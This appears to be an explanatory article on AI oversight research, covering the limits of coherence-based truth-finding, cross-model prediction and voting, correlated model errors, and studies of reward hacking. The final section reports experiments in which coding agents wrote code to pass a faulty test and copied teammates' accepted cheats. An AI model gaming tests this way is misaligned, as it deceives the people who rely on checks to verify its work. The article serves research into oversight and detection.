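The method can find only concepts that the model already treats as important. The researchers invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because mentions of the sun played no part in how it judged poems. On the helpfulness task, the search almost always gave every example the same label unless the researchers penalised contradictions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a similar theoretical result, that such methods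 succeed when the original model already closely approximates the process that produced the data.

Coherence also can't by itself separate what is true from what people would believe. "A careful person would accept this" is a coherent concept too, so labels that follow it should predict each other well. The misconceptions task is some evidence that coherence can still favor true answers, because many people believe the false ones. But those misconceptions are well documented, and a model may have read the corrections, while the diamond problem concerns cases where nobody has written a correction.

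### Asking models what other models will say

Models can also predict each other's answers, so researchers can apply the surprisingly popular rule from the truth serum literature. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried this with five open models of up to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times for the combined vote and predicted how the answers would divide. The questions covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and events after the models' training.

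The surprisingly popular rule, majority voting and several ways of weighting votes by confidence all failed to beat a single answer reliably. On the forecasting questions, every method did about as well as guessing. On the expert questions, doing the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule, by choosing the answer that was less popular than predicted, would have been right 80% of the time. The expert questions were few, and they came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators had screened out questions that leading models could answer, which made a wrong majority more likely.

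Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found the well-informed minority that the rule relies on. The models were better at predicting other models' answers than at finding the right answer, and their stated confidence poorly predicted whether they were correct.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Peer prediction gives honest models higher scores when they make the same mistakes, as the last row of the first table shows. Each model's answer is then better evidence of the other's answer, but no better evidence of the truth.

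Measurements suggest that errors are far from independent:

- Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a maths problem wrong, they settled on the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Different models' choices were also correlated, by as much as 0.35, when the question was just a random string of characters and there was nothing to know.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't pick it out.
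- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

The third finding is the most worrying for anyone who hopes that better models will be better at checking each other. Using models from several companies may still help if their errors differ. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement across different models identified correct solutions more reliably than a majority vote among one model's attempts. On one benchmark, it chose the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the single model's vote. The gain came from less correlated errors, so developers should measure how often models share mistakes before counting their votes.

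### Cheating that spreads

Models that start with different habits may lose them if they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents wrote programs to solve problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Honest agents could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, while cheating agents broke the instructions by writing code designed to pass it.

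When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, largely because one sentence in their instructions told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread to 59 of the 172 agents who saw them. Vaid suggests that a cheat shows other agents how to cheat, as well as signaling that cheating is allowed. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a rejected cheat was still the only example of code that passed.

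Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent, and 12% if the honest ones posted warnings about the faulty test. None of the agents cheated on the second problem.

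Qiu and colleagues kept models from reading each other's answers before checking them, and these results are a good reason to do the same. But many teams of agents share their work by design.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but most experiments used an OpenAI model that readily copied cheats. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents outside such experiments that seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a shared message board. It's unclear how much the board changed their behaviour, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.
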